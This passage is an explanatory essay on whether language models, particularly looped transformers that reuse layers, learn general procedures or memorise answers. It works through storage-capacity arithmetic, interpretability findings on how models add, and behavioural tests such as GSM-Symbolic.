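# Whether Models Trained on Ordinary Data Learn General Procedures or Memorise, and How to Tell

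## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. During training, engineers run it on a large amount of text and adjust it little by little to improve its predictions. A model trained this way can usually finish "36 + 59 =" correctly. It may have memorised the answer from its training text, or it may have learned a way of adding that also works for sums that weren't in the text. The difference matters most on problems unlike anything in the training text, because memorised answers don't cover them.

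One proposal is that a network's design can favour learning general procedures over memorising. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model that runs the same few layers many times before it produces each piece of its answer. One of their reasons was that this design does a great deal of computation with few parameters, which they hoped would "set a strong prior" favouring "meta-strategies, logic and abstraction, instead of memorizing". They added that such a model can learn from standard training data "with no specialized demonstrations".

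In statistics, a prior is a leaning that exists before the evidence comes in. For neural networks, the usual term is inductive bias. Many different settings of a network would fit the same training text equally well, and the architecture and training method make some of them more likely than others. So the sentence expresses only a hope that one kind of design favours one kind of solution. It appears in the paper's motivation, before any experiments, and cites earlier work on recurrent networks that learn algorithms as support. The idea returns near the end, again as a conjecture. The experiments mostly measure accuracy, and accuracy alone does not show how the model reached an answer.

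### Parameters, layers and computation

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed afterwards and hold everything the model retains from its training text. To process new text, the model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention step that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward step that transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

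*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) gives a simple count of the parameters in one layer. If the vectors have length d, attention needs four matrices of size d by d, and the feed-forward step expands the vector to length 4d and shrinks it back. That makes 4d² + 8d² = 12d² parameters. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so in an ordinary transformer, computation grows in proportion to the parameter count, and doubling the number of layers doubles both. The obvious way to get a lot of computation from few parameters is to use the same layers more than once.

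### How a looped model works

A network that does this is a looped model, or recurrent-depth model. The idea is older than the 2025 claim. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, trace the transformer version back to the Universal Transformer, which had no separate stages, and describe a later move towards designs with some layers before the loop and some after it. The model of Geiping and colleagues belongs to this later family. Its parts are a prelude P, a core block R and a coda C, and it works like this:

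```
e   = P(x)
s_0 = random numbers
s_i = R(e, s_(i-1))     for i = 1, ..., r
p   = C(s_r)
```

The prelude turns the input tokens x into vectors e. The model then draws a random starting state s_0. The core block takes in e together with the current state and puts out a new state, and it does this r times with the same parameters. The coda turns the last state into the probabilities p. (The printed formula in the paper has R in the last line, but the text assigns that step to the coda.)

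The loop receives the input e again at every pass. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, a method that finds the minimum of a function by many small corrections, each of which has to use the data. If the data entered only at the start, the outcome would depend only on the starting point. The random start serves a related purpose, since it encourages the loop to settle into the same state wherever it begins.

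The large model has eight layers, with two in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. When the core repeats 32 times, an input passes through 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers, which is the model's effective depth. The model has 3.5 billion parameters, with about 1.5 billion in the prelude and coda, 1.5 billion in the core and 0.5 billion in the table that maps tokens to vectors. Counting the core's parameters 32 times gives 1.5 + 48 + 0.5 = 50 billion, which agrees with the paper's estimate that the model can use as much computation as an ordinary one with 50 billion parameters.

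Training used a random number of repeats, 32 on average and occasionally far more, so that a user can choose the number later. A looped model can lose accuracy when it runs for more repeats than the task needs or than its training covered, which researchers call overthinking.

Ordinary models can use extra computation in another way, by writing out intermediate steps as text before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. A looped model can carry out several steps in its internal state without writing anything, which is called latent reasoning. According to Zhu and colleagues, a written token carries about 15 bits, while an internal state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 40,960 bits. The larger figure is an upper limit and doesn't measure how much information a model actually stores in that state.

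### From a stored answer to a meta-strategy

The terms in the claim form a rough scale, and 36 + 59 can serve for all of it.

Memorisation is the least general way for a model to answer correctly. The training text contained "36 + 59 = 95", or something very close, and the model reproduces it. Its correct answer is not evidence that it can solve 37 + 58.

A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer for only some inputs. For example, "add the tens, add the ones, write the results side by side" correctly gives 86 for 32 + 54, but it gives 815 instead of 95 for 36 + 59.

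A procedure works across a whole class of inputs, including unseen ones. The school method of addition is an example. To add 36 and 59, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. Rules of logical inference are procedures in the same sense.

Abstraction means that the procedure doesn't depend on the form of the question. Suppose a yearly journal published its first volume in 1960, and someone asks what year volume 36 came out. The answer is 1995, and its last two digits again come from 36 + 59, although the question contains neither a plus sign nor the number 59.

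A meta-strategy is a way of choosing, combining, adapting or acquiring procedures. Someone who computes 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1 because it is easier has chosen between two procedures. Someone who learns that the numerals are in base twelve has to adapt the school method, which would otherwise still give 95. In base twelve, 6 + 9 is one twelve and three, so they carry the one and write 93.

Real models do not fit neatly on this scale. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) followed this same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path inside the model estimates the size of the answer, another works out the last digit, and the two combine. This is neither a stored table of all sums nor the school method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in four openly available models. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama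 3 8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, each adding a little support for 158, until it becomes the most likely answer. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to simple patterns like these, and they call the whole a "bag of heuristics".

But enough partial rules may together cover a class completely. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. The same 28 neurons do the addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that the model computes the sum as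 a set of remainders. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and does the same for larger divisors. Each remainder fits many possible sums, but together they identify 14.

These pieces look like heuristics individually, but together they come close to a procedure. Because the model reuses them for both months and hours, they also form an abstraction. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the model's internal state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, which often changed the answer to February. The abstraction still has gaps. On month questions with steps of up to a year, the model got 82% right, and most of its errors came when the count ran past December. It also failed to give remainders after division by 12 when asked for them directly. Having a general adding mechanism evidently does not guarantee that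 the model can use it wherever it would help, a gap that a meta-strategy would address.

### Why one model can do both

Memorising and generalising are only partly alternatives, because a general procedure can use memorised facts. The school method of addition, for example, depends on knowing by heart that 6 + 9 = 15. In an example from Anthropic, Claude is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It first activates an internal representation of Dallas being in Texas, then a separate one of Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with a California one, the answer changed to Sacramento. The two facts come from memory but the step that joins them does not, so a single answer can involve both memorisation and generalisation.

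The same mixture appears in the parameters. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 into components and ranked them by how much changing each one affects the model's error, averaged over a large amount of text. Removing the low-ranked components suppressed word-for-word recitation of training passages. It also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, but the model largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions that supplied the relevant fact. They conclude that facts and arithmetic lie somewhere between recitation and reasoning. This does not prove that the model had memorised particular sums, since arithmetic may rely on specialised mechanisms in the same part of the weights.

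*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar but more formal definition. It separates the information a model holds about one specific dataset, called unintended memorisation, from the information it holds about the process that generated the data, called generalisation. Both are amounts, and a model can hold a lot of each. The balance can also shift during training. In an extreme case, called grokking, accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the network has fitted its training examples.

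### More repeats or fewer parameters

The 2025 claim involves both much computation and few parameters, so it is easy to confuse two separate claims. The first is that more repeats help when the number of parameters is fixed, and the second is that fewer parameters help when the amount of computation is fixed. A looped model uses more computation than an unlooped network with the same number of parameters, and has fewer parameters than an unlooped network that uses the same computation. Which claim a comparison tests depends on which of these networks is the baseline.

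*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) sets out both comparisons for a block of k layers looped L times. The same-parameter comparison is with the same k layers used once, which need far less computation. The same-compute comparison is with k × L distinct layers, which have L times as many parameters. The table shows the paper's results for one layer looped twelve times, on the task of adding 32 three-digit numbers.

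| Model | Parameters | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, used once | 1 | 1 | 0.0% |
| One layer, looped 12 times | 1 | 12 | 99.6% |
| Twelve distinct layers | 12 | 12 | 100.0% |

The looped model does much better than the model in the first row, and almost as well as the one in the third, which has twelve times as many parameters. This is good evidence that the task needs depth but not many parameters. It isn't evidence that having few parameters helped, since the larger model did at least as well.

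On ordinary text, the two comparisons give opposite results. Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models had better perplexity (a measure that is lower the better a model predicts unseen text) than models with the same number of parameters, but worse perplexity than models using the same compute. *CHASE* (2026) reports the same pattern for two different kinds of network. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) likewise finds that looping improves quality for little extra storage, while distinct layers generally make better use of a fixed amount of training computation. These results do not refute the hope about memorisation, because stored facts and general skill both lower perplexity, and a model could lose on the first while gaining on the second. Saunshi and colleagues make this narrower claim that looped models lean towards reasoning despite worse perplexity and memorisation.

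The details of each comparison need checking. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) compares a 12-layer model that makes up to three passes per layer with a 36-layer model that uses the same compute. The paper's same-parameter baseline has wider feed-forward steps to match the parameters added by the looping machinery. Parameter savings also tend to be smaller than the number of repeats suggests, because many designs loop only the middle layers. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, models with 2, 4 and 8 repeats have about 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of an unlooped model of equal width. "Same compute" can mean the same compute per token or over the whole training run. In the second case, a model that uses less compute per token trains on more text.

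Geiping and colleagues trained one control, with the same architecture and data but a single pass through the core. The looped model did better, especially on grade-school mathematics. The two models have the same number of parameters, but the looped model has an effective depth of 132 and the control has 8, so the comparison supports the claim about repeats. The paper did not test the 2025 statement's claim about a small parameter count. That would have needed an unlooped model with about as much computation as the looped one, and their budget allowed only one large run.

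### What counts as standard data

The other half of the statement is that no specialised demonstrations are necessary. Geiping and colleagues were contrasting their looped model with chain-of-thought models, which learn from long worked examples that someone has to construct. The claim holds in the sense that the looped model learned by predicting the next token, without being given examples of good intermediate states.

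The model did see worked reasoning in training. The paper describes the training mixture as "heavily skewed towards code and mathematical reasoning data", and the team also mixed in instruction data (requests paired with good answers). The sources include OpenMathInstruct and MetaMathQA, two collections of mathematics problems with written solutions, and sets named Magpie-Reasoning and reasoning-base-20k. Another source, CLRS-Text, spells out the steps of textbook algorithms. The mixture also contains a version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that the paper uses as a benchmark. Training on a benchmark's practice questions is common and does not leak its test questions, but it means the model had already seen that kind of problem with its solution. The team lacked the time and computing power to vary the mixture, so nobody can tell from this run how much of the model's skill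 came from the loop and how much from such material.

Removing the purpose-written sets would not settle the matter either, because any large collection of ordinary text will contain worked solutions from web pages, textbooks and forum answers. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but they had seen it use a different method internally. They suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to find its own way of doing arithmetic without writing out the steps, because no text demonstrates that. If so, worked solutions in the training text weaken a written explanation as evidence of reasoning more than they weaken a correct answer given without one, although the model could still have memorised such an answer from them.

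"Standard data" is best read as a matter of degree. Saunshi and colleagues trained their language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, books, code and papers, which is closer to the plain meaning of the phrase than the 2025 mixture. Researchers fully control the data only when they generate every example themselves, as in the addition task above, where the model sees "315 + 120 + 045 + 824 =" and the answer 1304, with no steps in between. Such data can't contain hidden worked solutions, but it is very different from ordinary text.

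## Why might much computation over few parameters favour procedures?

Geiping and colleagues put their hope into a single sentence, but other theory and experiments allow a fuller argument. It rests on four premises:

1. The number of parameters limits how much a model can store, and repeating layers adds no storage.
2. A procedure usually takes far less storage than a table of answers.
3. Shared layers push a model towards repeating the same operations, and they make stored facts available at every repeat.
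4. Repeating a small block of layers is enough, in principle, to carry out long procedures.

If all four hold, a looped model has little room to store tables but has everything it needs for procedures. Training might still not produce a procedure, and most of the objections concern whether it does.

### How much a parameter can store

To measure how much a model has stored, researchers need data with a known information content. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen names, birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles one yes-or-no question. Picking one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. The name and all the attributes together take about 60 bits per person, so 100,000 people take about 6 million bits. The better a trained model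 predicts the attributes, the more of those bits it must have stored.

Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, as long as each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to 1 bit. It fell much further when the biographies made up only an eighth of the training text and the rest was junk. The 2-bit figure therefore applies to thorough training on clean data, and models trained on ordinary text probably store less.

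Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on looped models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, as part of their work on the Ouro models. They trained networks with 1 million to 40 million parameters on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, again with 1,000 appearances of each. Some networks used their layers once and others looped them four times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping added computation but no storage. An unlooped model that used as much computation as a four-loop model would have about four times the parameters, and so about four times the storage. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) mentions a trade of memorisation capacity for reasoning ability, which can therefore exist only when the models compared use equal computation.

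Morris and colleagues measured a higher capacity than the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits and follows no pattern, so a model can only memorise. The amount stored grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated their figure from prediction errors and used quantisation, which means rounding the parameters to fewer digits, as a separate check, although Morris and colleagues describe the figure as an estimate from quantisation. The gap more likely comes from the training material. A model that learns biographies also has to learn the sentences around the facts and attach each fact to the right name, and the 2 bits count only the names and facts. Neither paper isolates the cause.

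Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a capacity of only about 0.8 bits per parameter in tiny networks trained to learn random answers to pairs of numbers. All these figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the most compact way to store something. In all the experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

In theory, a parameter could hold far more, because a number with unlimited digits can encode any amount of data. Tian and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets*, use this possibility in a proof about estimating an unknown smooth function from n examples. Their looped network packs a description of the function into its parameters, and the repeats decode it. With enough data and repeats, a fixed number of parameters can bring the error as close to zero as one likes, which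 an unlooped network of fixed size cannot do. Without its logarithmic factors, their bound on the looped network's error has the form

```
(B × T)^(-a)  +  (B × T) / n
```

where B is the number of parameters, T is the number of repeats, and a depends on how smooth the function is. The first part is the error that remains even with the best parameter values, and the second comes from having to fit those values to limited data. B and T appear only as a product. By this measure, more repeats make a model more complex just as more parameters do, so a small parameter count doesn't guarantee a simple model. The construction is also closer to reading out a stored table than to discovering a procedure.

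Real networks come nowhere near this. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. The first premise therefore holds in practice.

A limit on storage could lead to generalisation fairly directly. Morris and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of web text. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. Models trained on still more text memorised less about particular passages and predicted unseen text better. One theory, they write, is that a full model "is forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity". A model could share information by learning a rule that covers many examples.

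### Why a procedure takes less storage than a table

A lookup table for addition grows quickly with the number of digits. There are 1,000 × 1,000 pairs of numbers from 000 to 999. Their sums run from 0 to 1,998, so each answer takes about 11 bits, and the full table takes about 11 million bits. If a model stores 2 bits per parameter, it needs about 5.5 million parameters to hold this table.

| Numbers to add | Possible inputs | Bits per answer | Parameters for a full table |
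|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-digit numbers | 10⁴ | 7.6 | 38,000 |
| Two three-digit numbers | 10⁶ | 11 | 5.5 million |
| Four three-digit numbers | 10¹² | 12 | 6 trillion |
| 32 three-digit numbers | 10⁹⁶ | 15 | about 10⁹⁷ |

Because order doesn't matter, a table could store each combination of numbers only once. That would halve the table for two numbers, but a table for 32 numbers would still need more than 10⁶⁰ entries.

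The school method of addition requires storing the sums of the 100 pairs of single digits. Each sum is between 0 and 18 and takes about 4.3 bits to store, so all 100 take about 430 bits. The instructions for carrying and moving to the next column add a little more. The same few hundred bits are enough to add two numbers or 32, because a person can add each new number to a running total.

Statisticians have a general principle for such comparisons, called minimum description length. For data D, it recommends the hypothesis H with the smallest total

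```
L(H) + L(D | H)
```

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data once the hypothesis is known, including corrections of its mistakes. Suppose the data are the answers to n different sums of two three-digit numbers. A table costs 11n bits. If the school method costs 1,000 bits with all its instructions, it becomes the shorter description at about 90 sums, and its advantage grows with every further one.

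The length of a description depends on the language it is in, and a neural network may need many more bits for the school method than a person does. Song and Ye's experiments suggest how large the saving is in practice. Their networks learned division modulo a prime number, where every result is a remainder. For the prime 113, the training set had 6,328 examples of about 6.8 bits each, or about 43,000 bits in total. At 0.8 bits per parameter, a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. The smallest networks that solved both the training and unseen examples were slightly smaller than that, so what they learned was only a little more compact than a table.

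The comparison also depends on what the model has to store. To do well in training, it needs only the answers to the examples it sees. A table of those answers may fit easily even when a table for every possible input would be too large. A model that stored only the training answers would do perfectly in training and fail on new sums.

Ordinary training doesn't minimise description length either. It reduces the model's errors, which correspond to L(D | H), while the engineers fix the number of parameters in advance. Too few parameters will rule out a long table, but if both the table and the procedure fit, the limit doesn't favour the shorter one, so something else in training has to. One candidate, from earlier work that Song and Ye summarise, is weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking parameter values during training. It favours solutions that work with small values, and in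 some tasks the general solution is one of those.

### What sharing layers changes

The third premise is about how a model uses its storage. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". An ordinary transformer has to recall in its early layers that John Lennon performed the song, and then in later layers that his spouse was Yoko Ono. If training has put the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the early layers, the model identifies Lennon too late to use that fact. It would need a second copy in its later layers, but nothing in training encourages one if the fact never came up as a second step. A looped model runs the same layers again, so one copy is enough.

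Kohli and colleagues saw this difference in small networks trained on invented facts. When they tested combinations of facts that had never been combined with any others during training, an ordinary eight-layer network could find the intermediate item but failed to take the second step. A four-layer network looped twice learned to take both steps.

The benefit depends on which layers repeat and in what order. In the model of Geiping and colleagues, the prelude and coda run only once, so facts stored there are not available at every repeat. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model named Loopie that runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. Once Loopie reaches its third layer, it can no longer retrieve a fact stored in the first, just as in an ordinary transformer.

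Even when the whole block repeats, a model may need several repeats to retrieve a stored fact. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) taught looped models the biographies of different numbers of people. After each repeat, they used a small trained decoder to predict the person's attributes from the model's internal state. In models with eight repeats, nearly all the information the decoder could eventually read was available after about 3.8 repeats with 20,000 people, 5.5 with 50,000 and 6.7 with 100,000. A model that needs most of its repeats to recall one fact has few left for combining it with others.

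This slowness comes partly from training the models with feedback only on the output of their last repeat. When Massoli and colleagues gave feedback after every repeat, with a separate output stage for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first repeat. Even with feedback only at the end, looped models made facts readable earlier than unlooped networks of the same effective depth. So sharing parameters seems to make stored facts more accessible, though not automatically at every step.

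The other half of the premise is that shared layers restrict a model to repeated operations. A looped network that adds a long list of numbers has to learn the adding step only once, whereas an unlooped network has to learn it separately in each layer that performs it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues conjecture that sharing layers greatly reduces the set of possible solutions that training has to search, so it needs fewer examples to find a repeated procedure. They suggest this may explain why their looped models learned some synthetic reasoning tasks from less data.

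But a loop doesn't have to do the same thing every time. Saunshi and colleagues prove that one looped layer can imitate an unlooped network, even if that network's layers all differ. The looped layer contains all the distinct layers side by side, counts its repeats, and switches to the right part each time. If the original network has R distinct layers, the looped layer needs about R times as many attention heads and a feed-forward step about R times as wide, so with many distinct layers, looping saves no parameters. A shared block is therefore largely limited to repeating the same operation only if it is also small. The core block in the model of Geiping and colleagues has 1.5 billion parameters, which gives it considerable freedom to act differently on different repeats.

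### What repetition can do in principle

Several theorems support the fourth premise. The most general one, also by Saunshi and colleagues, shows that looping can replace chain of thought. For any ordinary transformer that reads an input of fixed length, writes m intermediate tokens and then answers, some looped transformer gives the same answer after m loops. The looped transformer's block has only a few more layers than the original has in total.

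The looped model gets m blank tokens after its input as working space. It counts its loops and fills in one blank per loop. Attention copies the latest result to the next position, and the feed-forward step converts it into the vector the model would have received for a written token. The proof assumes that the original model always writes its most probable token and that m is known in advance. The looped model also needs slightly longer vectors, with the extra length growing as the logarithm of n + m. The theorem covers any chain of thought, so a looped model can imitate a faulty heuristic as exactly as a correct procedure.

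Some tasks need far fewer loops than steps. One example is adding 32 digits and reporting only the last digit of the total. A person would add the digits one at a time, in 31 steps. They can also be added in pairs to give 16 partial results, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes five rounds. Saunshi and colleagues prove that one layer can do this in five loops, and that it can combine n elements in log₂ n loops under any operation that forms a mathematical group.

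For the digits, the formulas give vectors of 30 numbers and a feed-forward step with 124 units. These include 10 × 10 = 100 units, enough for one per pair of digits. So even this ideal procedure has room for a small memorised table in its feed-forward step, and the loop lets the procedure handle 10³² possible inputs.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues prove a similar result about chains of facts. Each fact is a link between two items, such as "A taught B" or "B taught C". Most links are stored in the parameters and some are in the prompt, and the model must determine whether any chain of links leads from one item to another. A single looped layer can answer every such question in a number of loops that grows with log₂ D, where D is the largest number of links needed to get from any item to another it connects to. After finding the chains of two links, the model can join pairs of them into chains of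 four, then eight, doubling the length each time. For D = 1,000, about ten doublings are enough.

The theorem assumes a model very different from a real language model. The vectors must have length 2n, so a network of 10,000 people would need vectors of 20,000 numbers. Each position must attend to all the others, whereas language models normally attend only to earlier tokens. A simple yes-or-no threshold replaces part of the usual layer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues note that the theorem does not by itself explain why their looped models did better in experiments.

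All these theorems show that suitable parameter values exist, which is necessary for the argument, but they do not show that training will find them.

### Where the argument can fail

A limit on storage matters only if the model reaches it. The 3.5-billion-parameter model of Geiping and colleagues has few parameters relative to its computation, but at 2 bits per parameter it can still store about 7 billion bits. That is enough for more than 600 copies of the full addition table for two three-digit numbers. The table for two-digit numbers, which includes 36 + 59, would take about 0.001% of its parameters.

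Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. A model of that size can't memorise all of its training text, so it has to generalise somewhere, but not necessarily on every task. Short sums are common in ordinary text and take little space to store, so a model can memorise them. Limited storage is a much stronger reason to expect a general procedure on tasks with too many possible inputs to list, such as adding 32 numbers.

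Heuristics also take little storage. A rule that adds tens and ones separately and never carries is shorter than the school method, and it gives the right answer whenever the ones add up to 9 or less, as they do for 55 of the 100 pairs of digits. If the training text has only 20 different sums that need a carry, a model can memorise those answers in about 150 bits, which may well be less than it needs to store the carrying step. Memorising all 4,500 two-digit sums that need a carry would take about 34,000 bits, clearly more than the full procedure. Limited storage therefore favours a procedure only when the training data contain enough cases where the simpler rules fail. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in large models is at least consistent with this.

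Speed of learning may matter more than storage. Song and Ye tested this by training two-layer networks of many sizes on half of all possible divisions for a given prime. For each size, they measured how long a network took to get 99% of the unseen divisions right. They also trained networks of the same size on an equal amount of data with random answers, to measure how long pure memorisation takes.

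The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the unseen ones. Somewhat larger networks generalised straight away, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the training set. Still larger ones memorised first and generalised later, a pattern called grokking. Grokking began near the size at which memorising becomes faster than generalising, on average about a third below it. Larger networks memorise sooner because the same data fill less of their capacity. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, a dataset that fills half of a network's capacity takes about 3,100 passes through the data to memorise, and one that fills a tenth takes about 37.

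This is the most direct evidence that fewer parameters can favour a general solution, but the reason differs from the one in the storage argument. The mid-sized networks still had room to memorise, but generalising was quicker for them. The larger networks often found the general solution too, but later. The experiments covered unlooped networks on modular arithmetic, and the exact point of the switch depended on the training settings.

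Looped models can also memorise first. In experiments by Kohli and colleagues, a network with four loops fitted its training examples after roughly 100 passes through the data. Looping also made it possible for the network to handle facts it had never seen in combination, but only after thousands of passes. Reviewing the advantages attributed to looping, Gao and colleagues likewise warn that "These benefits are not automatic". Looped models can drift, overthink or do all their useful work in the first few repeats.

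If looped models do lean towards procedures, the small number of parameters may not be the cause. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) argues that looping changes how a model's error varies with its parameters, and so changes the path that training takes. Saunshi and colleagues trained an unlooped model with a penalty that pushed its blocks of layers to resemble one another. The best version reasoned better than the same model without the penalty, and was no worse at predicting text or recalling facts. Its blocks could still differ, because it kept the full number of parameters, but they became so alike that much of this freedom may have gone unused. The result still suggests that repeating an operation matters apart from any shortage of storage.

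A model can have too few parameters to learn the task at all, as Song and Ye's smallest networks did. Because procedures rely on memorised facts, a shortage of parameters could damage reasoning along with memorisation. Song and Ye found a range of sizes in which networks were large enough to learn division but not so large that they memorised first. They could find that range because they had only one task and controlled every example. Ordinary text contains many tasks, and the best size for one may be too small for another.

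## Which tests of behaviour separate a procedure from recall?

Theory can suggest what a network is likely to learn, but it can't show what a particular model has learned. The most direct way to find out is to ask the model questions. A question is useful if memorisation, a heuristic and a procedure would lead to different answers. "36 + 59 =" is a poor question because a model that has stored the answer and a model that carries the 1 both give 95.

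*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as retrieving previously seen text almost exactly, which typically works only if the question has barely changed. Most tests therefore make larger changes to a question and check whether the model still answers correctly. The tests differ in what they change, and all of them can give misleading results.

### Unseen questions

In a controlled experiment, researchers can generate every possible question, train a model on some and test it on the rest, as Song and Ye did with division. A model that has learned a procedure will answer the withheld questions correctly, whereas one that has only memorised answers can get them right only by luck.

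A heuristic answers some withheld questions correctly, and how many depends on which questions the researchers withhold. For example, an addition rule that never carries would get about 55% of a random set of withheld two-digit sums right, which researchers could mistake for a half-learned procedure. The same rule scores 0% on withheld sums whose ones digits add up to 10 or more. A good test needs many cases where simple rules fail and a separate score for those cases.

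Near matches can also raise the score. If the training text contained "59 + 36 = 95", a model that ignores the order of the numbers could answer "36 + 59 =" from memory.

It is hard to know what ordinary text a model has seen. Companies rarely publish their training data, and even public data may contain a test question in different words. So researchers who test finished language models mostly have to write questions that are unlikely to be in the data.

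### New combinations of known parts

Suppose a set of invented facts covers 1,000 people and ten relations, such as "spouse of" or "teacher of", each linking every person to one other. That makes 10,000 facts and 100,000 two-step questions, such as "Who is the spouse of Anna's teacher?" Training can include every fact but only some of the two-step questions. A model that memorised whole questions fails on those left out of training. A procedure that looks up the teacher and then the spouse works for those too. A heuristic, such as picking whichever person appears most often alongside Anna, will sometimes give the correct answer.

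A correct answer is less informative when the facts come from ordinary text. Many pages mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together, so a model could connect Dallas directly with Austin without going through Texas.

A model can also fail a test without having simply memorised complete answers. The ordinary networks that Kohli and colleagues tested, for example, failed on new combinations because of where they had stored the facts.

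### Longer problems

A model that memorised its training data should fail as soon as problems become longer than those it trained on, while one that learned a perfect procedure should keep working. Real models usually fall in between, with accuracy dropping gradually as problems get longer.

Such a decline does not prove recall, because a correct procedure can make slips. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its slips are independent and it never corrects them, it gets a problem of n steps right with probability

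```
p × p × ... × p  =  p^n
```

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would solve about 60% of ten-step problems (0.95¹⁰) and about 36% of twenty-step problems (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it would solve 82% of the twenty-step problems.

But a heuristic can produce the same kind of curve. The rule that never carries gives the right answer only if no column except the leftmost adds up to 10 or more. For n-digit numbers, the probability of this is about 0.55^(n−1), or 55% for two digits, 9% for five and 0.5% for ten. Accuracy falls more steeply, but the curve has the same shape as that of a procedure with a high error rate.

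Repeating a question can show whether a model's errors are random slips in a procedure or the result of a heuristic. Random slips produce different wrong answers on different attempts, so a model that solves a problem 60% of the time will usually give the right answer more often than any other. A heuristic produces the same wrong answer each time. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) took three exam questions that the model had previously answered correctly but sometimes failed, and ran each one 20 times, partly to see whether taking the most common answer would help. Another check is whether accuracy on single steps, multiplied together over all the steps, predicts accuracy on long problems.

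Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind on language models in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, turned each into a template whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions from each template. They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and a set with a clause that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

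| Model | Original | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy falls faster as clauses accumulate, and take this as a sign of pattern matching. For Gemma2-9b-it, the first extra clause lowers accuracy by 14% of its previous value and the second by 39%. The two falls should be about the same if each clause adds an equally difficult step, but the clauses differ in difficulty. In the paper's example about the cost of a phone call, the first adds another change in the price per minute, much like one already in the question. The second adds a 25% discount that applies only if the bill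 exceeds $10. The accuracy of o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, does not decline.

### The same problem with changed details

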